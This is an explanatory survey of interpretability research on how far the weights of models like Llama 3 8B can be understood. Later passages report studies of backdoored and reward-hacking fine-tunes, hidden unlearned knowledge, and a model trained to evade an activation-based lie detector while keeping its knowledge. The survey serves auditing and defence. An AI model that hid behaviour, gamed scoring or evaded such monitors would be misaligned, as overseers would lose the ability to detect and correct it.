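Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied this test to group operations. They combined parts of the two rival explanations with structure missing from both, and could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee, which is fairly strong evidence that both were incomplete.

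ARC supported the work of Gross and colleagues but considers proofs unworkable for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of the small effects that the explanation ignores. Suppose there are 100 such effects, each raising or lowering a score by 0.01. A proof must allow for a change of 1, in case they all point the same way, even though the typical total is only about 0.1 if their directions are unrelated. As networks grow, the number of small effects increases and the guarantees become too weak to be useful.

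ARC prefers to assume that effects are unrelated unless someone has found a connection. People reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, a 2024 draft by Gabriel Wu, applied this approach to the transformer that Gross and colleagues had studied. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven lower bounds, but they come without a guarantee and may be wrong if two effects that seem unrelated are connected.

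### Large random networks are easier than tiny trained ones

ARC's clearest success since it released AlgoZoo is with untrained MLPs, whose weights are random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate such a network's average output without running it. For example, suppose a neuron multiplies two independent standard normal inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. The sum has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, so its average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. The method carries such averages from layer to layer, along with the correlations between neurons and measures of how the activations depart from a normal distribution.

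For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 328,000 weights), this method beat random sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation. In some cases, it was as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the calculations. It sometimes gave reasonable estimates for events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect.

So ARC can do this for a random network with 328,000 weights but not for a trained one with 432. The main obstacle is evidently the structure that training creates, not the number of parameters. A method that tracks only pairs of variables can miss such structure. For example, if one coin always shows heads when two others match and tails when they don't, any two of the three coins look unrelated. In a random network, three-way connections like this between neurons are weak, and ARC's method can ignore most of them. Training can make a few of them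 strong and make the output depend on them, and ARC does not yet know how to find those few.

The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC offered at least $100,000 in prizes in a contest to improve it. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used random networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closed on 17 October 2026. When ARC announced the contest, it wrote that good estimates for trained networks are challenging "even for tiny models". In June 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" of finding and using structure in weights.

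### What this means for eight billion parameters

Llama 3 8B has about 19 million times as many parameters as the 16-neuron network that ARC could not fully explain. This may mean that a full explanation of Llama is very distant. ARC thinks that understanding AlgZoo is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. Llama might find the second-largest number by a simpler method, but it also has many neurons that interact densely, and explanations of it hold only approximately. These are the two problems that stopped ARC.

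The other reading is that ARC's standard asks for more than useful understanding requires. I find this convincing for most everyday purposes.

ARC's partial account of the 432-parameter network failed the test, but it was enough to design a better network by hand. Running the network is a quick and reliable way to learn that it is right 95.3% of the time, so no derivation is needed for that. ARC now concentrates on matching random sampling, which it considers easier than full understanding.

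The stricter standard matters most for failures too rare to show up in tests. In an example from ARC, a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect the failure. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in all.

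Even then, people might not understand the model. ARC thinks the explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as hard to read. Human text has no mathematical description, so ARC tentatively plans to learn about the text from samples and analyze only the model mechanistically. Its reason is that training may have shaped the model to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the data that way. ARC has spent very little time on this part.

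*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that mechanistic methods can match any other way of estimating what a network does, given a record of how it was trained. If so, researchers could work out how often one chess program beats another without having them play. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist. In *returning to arc* (2026), he gives a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

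## Reading the weights of very small language models

The attribution graph for the Dallas question explains one answer to one prompt. Llama 3 8B's weights are the same for every prompt, so an explanation of them would also cover inputs that nobody has tried. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe a central obstacle in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which is that some large connections in a network serve no purpose. They studied single prompts mainly to avoid these connections. The language models whose weights researchers have tried to read from end to end are all at least 60 times smaller than Llama 3 8B.

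### Large connections that serve no purpose

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 numbers. The model has no rescaling steps, so they could multiply its matrices together to find the direct effect of one part on another. For example, multiplying a token's embedding by the output matrix gives the fixed amount that the token adds to each possible next token's logit. They call these products virtual weights because the model never stores them separately.

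The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and kept its error as a separate term. The model's dimensions give these totals:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to outputs | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions to outputs, through attention | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions to features, through attention | 84 million |
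| Features to outputs | 17 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, for attention scores | 105 million |

That is about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters, so the model can't set them all independently. For example, the almost 17 million direct connections between tokens come from two tables with 2.1 million numbers in total. When training strengthens one connection, it changes others as a side effect. Interference weights are the connections that end up irrelevant or harmful.

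In "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", even though the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The attention and MLP paths outweigh this weight. No path gives "E" its highest score, but all of them score it fairly highly, so its total is the highest.

Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output, the formula is

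effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

where s is how active the source is and p is the probability that the model gives to that output. Suppose "IN" is the current token once in every 1,000 tokens. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.00032. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.00000045, about 700 times less, because a small push makes little difference to a very unlikely token. In the real model, the effectiveness of the "utions" weight was about 1,000 times below that of the best weights from "IN".

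A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the researchers needed a billion tokens to estimate the average. They did this only for samples of weights.

A weight's size was an unreliable guide to its purpose. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text made sense, since they favoured pieces of Chinese characters. But for a feature that activates at line breaks in code, the largest positive weights came from positions in the text, and position signals arriving through attention nearly cancelled them. Effectiveness was a better guide than size. In every group of connections, the most effective weights were helpful, and the best of them scored at least ten times higher than any harmful weight. Further down the ranking, helpful and harmful weights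 were mixed.

The researchers then removed the least effective weights:

| Share removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.07 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 7% less probability. That drop is modest, but the remaining 15% is still 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly as many as the original model has, seriously damaged performance.

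A better score probably wouldn't shorten the list much, because 47.6% of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the help, but that is still 8 million weights, and removing all the others together could have effects that the estimate doesn't include. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the same model would need fewer connections between better units.

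In Llama 3 8B, the direct connections between tokens alone would number 16.4 billion, twice the number of weights in the model. Its rescaling steps also depend on the text, so the products of its matrices are no longer fixed. To use this approach, researchers would need units with far fewer useful connections between them. They would also need scores that take less computation, because Turner and colleagues say theirs scale well only for weights that lead directly to outputs.

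### Splitting the matrices into simple pieces

Parameter decomposition looks for better units by splitting each weight matrix W into a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece reads one direction v and writes one direction u. If the input contains 3 units of v, the piece adds 3u to the output. A piece resembles a transcoder entry, but the pieces and the remainder add up to the model's actual weights.

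A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, look for pieces that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible and are mostly unnecessary for any given input. An earlier method estimated the importance of each piece, ran the model with only the most important few and trained those pieces to reproduce the original model's output. The 2025 method instead trains a second network to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, which leaves the piece unchanged if g = 1 and can weaken it by any amount if g = 0. Training penalises any resulting change in the output.

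The random numbers keep the test from missing pieces whose effects cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together could miss that the model uses these two. Weakening them by different amounts changes the logit, which shows that the model uses them.

Applying the method to text required another change, because the second network needs to take the rest of the sequence into account. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If the second network receives only one token's activations at a time, it may have to give both uses of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for what comes after "manager".

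Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out its embedding table. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unnecessary pieces. Training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

1. The change in the model's predictions under the most damaging combination found.
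2. The change under random combinations.
3. The total importance of the pieces on each token.
4. An extra charge for pieces that many tokens need, which discourages one piece from doing several jobs.
5. The size of the remainder.

The researchers allowed 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 matrices. About 10,000 ended up in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The model's loss depended on which pieces they kept:

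| Pieces kept | Loss | Same loss reached after |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% of training |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the pieces whose importance is above zero, the model typically gives the correct token about 20% less probability. This is a respectable result for replacing every layer at once, which few methods attempt. The method doesn't pass Leo Gao's replacement test, because the pieces are still lists of numbers rather than descriptions. A second neural network chooses the pieces for each token, and it would also need to be explained.

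Removing the supposedly unnecessary pieces can damage the model. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of pieces to remove raised the KL divergence from the original model to 0.83, and a 160-step search raised it to 25, which made the predictions useless. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but they acknowledge that theirs is not at all robust to the longer search.

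They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs. VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives. VPD's clearer advantage is that it also works on attention. Many of the attention pieces span several heads, so the researchers could follow one behaviour, such as attending to the previous token, without treating each head as a unit.

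They could also change how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, got better results by training just the one piece whose description mentioned only German. Such edits are evidence that the pieces correspond to something real in the model, although a dictionary might allow similar edits.

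### Decomposing larger models

*Interpreting language model parameters*, a post announcing the VPD paper, calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later results are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one matrix from each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which another piece was active, then asked it to find the odd one out, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

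| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 57% |

VPD's pieces could be recognised only at chance level in Gemma and barely above it in Qwen. Cao and colleagues ran this competing method themselves, so its inventors might get better results with other settings.

ASPD trains a dictionary of activations alongside the pieces and pairs each piece with one dictionary entry, which determines when the piece is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers. This makes the method practical for larger models. VPD requires the pieces to add up to the original weights and the unnecessary ones to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements after finding that they had mixed or negative effects. This makes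 ASPD much closer to a transcoder, which they show is a special case of their approach.

They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. As of late 2026, this appears to be the largest language model decomposed in every layer. They used the pieces to study a circuit that earlier researchers found for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". One head attends to the repeated name and helps later heads avoid it. Removing one pair of pieces from the head's query and key weights suppressed most of that attention. However, some pieces were less specific than expected. One responded to any token after a name, although the researchers were looking for a piece that signaled the token after "John".

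In Qwen3 8B, which is about the size of Llama 3 8B, they decomposed only one attention matrix, roughly 0.2% of the weights, into 36,864 pieces. At the same number per matrix, the 224 matrices in Llama 3 8B's layers would need about 8.3 million pieces. To meet VPD's original aims, those pieces would also have to add up to the real weights and pass the removal tests across all 32 layers. In the discussion of the VPD post, one of its authors says the method would have trouble separating many mechanisms in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

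### Training a model to be readable

It may be easier to train a readable network than to untangle an existing one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models whose weights were mostly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read and write only a few numbers in the residual stream, which makes training less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

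The models learned from Python code. The researchers tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability for the correct answer, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

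The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Because this number is small, Gao and colleagues hope that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance.

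Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is a small example of the fourth standard of understanding, predicting behaviour on new inputs. The published account of this circuit leaves out 59 neurons and attention channels.

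The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Meta used 1.3 million chip-hours to train Llama 3 8B, so a sparse equivalent would need between 130 million and 1.3 billion if the same ratio held. In a post about the work, Gao considers it unlikely that anyone will ever use the method to train frontier models directly. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes it as challenging to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

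### Small circuits that mislead

A small, readable circuit can still give a false account of the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then used the same search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, although there is no reason to expect the full model to have this skill. The sensible version, choosing "she" or "he", needed about ten nodes.

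Drori also studied sentences with two people, where "him" or "her" should refer to the first. The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two people had different genders. When both had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They probably picked the opposite of the second person's gender, a shortcut the full model can't have relied on.

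In a comment on the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested an explanation, which is that a search in a large network can remove important parts whose effects happen to cancel, and so produce almost any result with few nodes. Removing random or deliberately damaging combinations of parts would make this harder. Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. Drori blames the search and doesn't conclude that sparse training itself is a mistake.

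Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks by asking when a single weight matters across all of a model's text. For each weight in a sample from the MLPs, a language model wrote a rule, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one is a word". The researchers then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule had to restore at least 75% of the weight's effect, while the opposite rule could restore at most 25%. These shares of the nonzero weights passed reliably on new text:

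| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still have no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, and a full explanation would have to include what the weight does.

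### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a dense model with four layers and connected the two with bridges, which translate activations in both directions before each attention and MLP block. During training, they ran hybrids that started in one model and finished in the other, and penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

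To test the bridges, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for the quotation mark's type from double to single, and translated this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while", though the effect was weaker.

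These two results show that the bridges can carry a meaningful change from one model to the other, but not that the dense model works out the answer in the same steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. Heimersheim thinks a working language model that people could fully interpret would be worth building even in the near term. It would prove that such a model is possible, and bridges could make it a reference for checking explanations of ordinary models.

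A bridged model for Llama 3 8B would need to be sparse and still match all 32 layers on ordinary text, which is not feasible at current efficiency. Gao and colleagues suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusals. This would take less computing but leave the rest of the model unexplained.

### A model with few active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit how many neurons are active and leave the weights dense. Their October 2026 model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute at each token. A language model used descriptions of individual neurons to judge whether they would activate on a text. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model with a similar loss; guessing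 would be right 50% of the time.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons, including one for hunger and several that promote verbs, are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. For 15 other prompts, the typical circuit had 12 neurons. Like the neuron graphs for Llama 3.1 8B, these circuits don't explain attention.

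The model is also useful for testing other methods, because its neurons are already sparse and mostly readable. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving each the correct numbers of total and active entries. On average, each neuron's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that of the closest transcoder entry, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder. Even the transcoder recovered the neurons only roughly, and the conditions were much more favourable than in Llama 3 8B, where nobody knows the correct numbers.

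Each neuron in a smaller dense layer trained to imitate the sparse one combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. This supports the superposition hypothesis for a deliberately compressed layer, but doesn't show that ordinary training combines roles to the same extent.

Making a model's activity sparse seems to require a much smaller increase in size than making its weights sparse. Across 35 versions of the model, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. If that held at eight billion parameters, developers could train a new, comparable model with more readable neurons. Explaining the existing Llama 3 8B this way would mean training wide, sparse layers to imitate its MLPs. Transcoders already do that, but they would have to recover the model's own mechanisms much more accurately than they did in this test.

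## What partial understanding can be used for, and whether more is needed

Nobody can fully explain what Llama 3 8B's weights do, but many practical jobs may not require it. An engineer who wants to catch dangerous requests, change how a model behaves or find out what someone has trained it to do might need to understand only a few dozen neurons.

### Neurons as detectors and steering tools

Most tools for these jobs need training, either on labelled examples or to learn a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap tested whether the MLP neurons of open models could do the same jobs without extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons based on the passages that most activate each one, its automatically generated description and the words the J-lens gives for its output. To detect text about making explosives, for example, one could find a neuron whose description and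 output words match that topic, run the model on a new text and flag the text if the neuron is strongly active.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron can respond to a harmful request that avoids obvious words, because the model has already processed what the words mean. A trained classifier can do that too, and it can also combine many weak signals and learn from the labels how to separate harmful text from harmless text. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples yet, such as when a new kind of misuse first appears.

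Neurons worked better for steering. Researchers can add a neuron's direction d to the residual stream even in contexts that don't activate the neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that adding the direction changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Successful steering is limited evidence of what a direction means. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also trained two directions that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. If every direction stood for one concept, adding more of a direction would only strengthen its concept. Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. A neuron's own direction may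 have more consistent effects, but a test at one strength can't establish that.

Steering also works poorly when people don't know what they are looking for. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. A general-purpose direction, built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

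### Finding hidden behaviour

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit fine-tuned models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, the test covered 68 LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Ten were harmless controls. The other 58 had hidden effects, such as making the model treat false claims as true, exploit loopholes in task scoring or assume the user is a particular gender. Some models gave hints about a secret word but would not confirm a correct guess.

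The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which knew nothing about how each model had been trained. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set:

| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the largest changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Both of these, and readings of individual neurons | 75% |

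One adapter made the model talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor still identified it all three times using neuron readings. Fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons that already had a role in the original model, so their existing descriptions give clues about the new behaviour.

The neuron readings account for 14 of the 35 percentage points between the first and last rows. The other 21 came from a tool that doesn't require knowing what any neuron does. The test may also have been easier than a real audit, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clearer traces than broad training would. Claude Opus 5.5 both produced and judged the answers, though it judged them against a description of the training. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its original, so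 it could be used on the Instruct version of Llama 3 8B but not on the base version, which has no earlier trained model to compare it with.

Anthropic has also used partial readings to examine its own commercial models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. Such checks are necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description can improve reconstruction without accurately describing the model's reasoning.

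### Knowledge that an exam misses

Looking inside a model can also reveal that an ordinary test has given the wrong answer. Shone and Dunlap's study, for example, included models that had gone through unlearning, or training to forget dangerous knowledge. On WMDP-cyber, the usual cybersecurity exam, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some of these models got only about 25% right when they had to choose a letter from A to D, no better than guessing.

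The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state moved some suppressed answers back to first place. So few neurons probably couldn't store all those answers, which suggests that the knowledge was still elsewhere in the network.

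The methods hid knowledge in two main ways. Some, including those that looked most successful on the exam, made the model disrupt its own calculations when it read text about cybersecurity. Others let the model work out the answer and then suppressed it shortly before the output. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a separate study with a similar conclusion, in which models that had passed standard tests of forgetting did less well when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts.

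### When simple methods do as well

Learned dictionaries have often failed to do anything that simpler tools can't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary methods on 113 tasks with two possible answers, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, and the researchers repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries.

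For each task, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of each text and trained probes to classify the texts. Some probes used the activations directly. Others used only the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average activity differed most between the two classes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers imitated someone who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new texts. They tested whether adding dictionary probes to the options improved the results on those new texts.

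With plenty of training data, the procedure chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Dictionaries also brought no average improvement when there were few examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They were often worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. The researchers had expected dictionaries to help more in these difficult conditions. If a dictionary already has an entry for living rooms, for instance, a few examples should be enough to find it.

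Being able to read the entries helped a little. A probe for spotting the phrase "living room" used eight entries, including one that responded to mentions of living rooms and another that responded to scientific equipment. A language model ranked the entries by relevance, and keeping only the most relevant one raised the probe's AUC on the altered texts by 0.024. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The researchers also used dictionaries to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns, but simple methods could do that too.

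Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. It found that dictionary probes for harmful requests generalised worse than ordinary linear probes, and gave dictionary research a lower priority.

Dictionaries also did badly on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests how well different methods steer the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards a given concept. More recent work attributes part of this to how researchers chose and labelled the entries. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to do both and got results close to LoRA fine-tuning. This suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions but that the original labels were unreliable for finding them. But a dictionary that needs labelled examples for every concept loses much of its advantage over methods that learn from those examples directly.

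These comparisons don't rule out other uses for neurons and dictionaries. Someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for, but an auditor may not know what kind of behaviour a model is hiding. Neurons and dictionaries have a better chance of being useful in such audits, and the audit of 68 adapters is some evidence that neurons are.

### The pragmatic case

The disappointing results with dictionaries influenced a wider argument about what interpretability should aim for. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They now choose problems they think matter for the safety of very advanced AI, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for problems that researchers can't yet test directly. The adapter audit is a good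 example because it stands in for searching a real model for hidden aims, and the researchers know the right answers.

The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail. It also says researchers can explore out of curiosity, without a task in mind, but should set a time limit and then check their findings on a proxy task.

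Work on dictionaries provides the best argument for this approach. Researchers put great effort into making dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately and succeeded, but only comparisons with simple probes showed how little this helped on practical tasks. Nanda also doubts that full understanding is achievable. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, writes that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

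Critics object that useful tools may not be enough to solve alignment. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* points out that ambitious research could in principle provide guarantees, such as certainty that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, while pragmatic research might only make existing safety methods somewhat better. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The reader's example is Newton, who could not have predicted what a theory of mechanics would be good for, especially before he had the theory.

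*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that reviewers compare methods that look inside a model with methods that don't, even though looking inside takes extra effort. As a result, the research that continues is whatever beats the benchmark, even if it explains nothing. The paper gives natural language autoencoders as an example, because their descriptions can be made up and no one can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

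### The ambitious case

Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing one value at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the picture can remain misleading for a long time. Understanding the model's internals is more like using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, so the programmer may suddenly notice several wrong assumptions. Gao thinks this internal view matters most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. For example, an honest model and one pretending to be honest could give identical answers in every test.

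Gao's other main argument is that very advanced AI will probably look quite different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working. Gao compares relying on a method without knowing why it works to fixing software by changing random settings until the problem goes away.

The unlearning results partly support the comparison with a debugger. Judging by the exam, the knowledge was gone, but looking inside the models showed how it was hidden. The researchers did this with a partial account of the network, so the example is better evidence for looking inside a network than for explaining all of it. The argument about future models is harder to assess. General principles might carry over, but it isn't clear that even the addition mechanism found in Llama 3.1 8B exists in Llama 3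 8B.

Gao answers the charge that ambitious research lacks measurable results by saying that it has good measures, including his replacement test, but scores badly on them. He also sees progress. A well-known 2022 circuit for completing sentences with the right name contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. OpenAI's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained the sparse models to be readable.

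The best argument for seeking full understanding may come from a comment on Gao's essay. When developers use an internal signal to select or train models, they also favour models that hide the signal. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to evade a method that uses activations to detect whether a model recognises a fact. After this training, the reading fell to the level expected for facts the model had never learned, although the model could still use the knowledge when given a trigger. The commenter thinks full understanding may be harder to fool, and would help developers correct the cause instead of the signal. No current explanation of a language model is complete enough to test this.

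A sceptical commenter replies that even fairly reliable answers are difficult to get, because when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate. If the ambitious side would accept answers that are merely more reliable, the commenter doesn't see how it differs from the pragmatic side. The commenter likes most of the ambitious research projects and suspects that the two sides mostly agree on what to do next.

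### What would count as failure, and what changed in 2026

The two sides do differ on when to give up. Nanda's team considers a method to have failed if a simple alternative does just as well on a worthwhile task, however much the method seems to explain. Gao doesn't yet count today's zero scores on the strictest tests as failure. Failure would presumably mean that explanations stop improving on progressively stricter tests, but Gao sets no deadline. He names a possible milestone, an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model with about 117 million parameters. Llama 3 8B has almost 70 times as many.

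Gao also worries that researchers have little reason to pursue stricter tests. A more rigorous study may produce a result that looks no more impressive than an older one, and few people want to publish that. He proposes that the field give rigour more credit.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to both essays, argues that each side is partly right. It credits the pragmatic side with basing its work on real behaviour and data.

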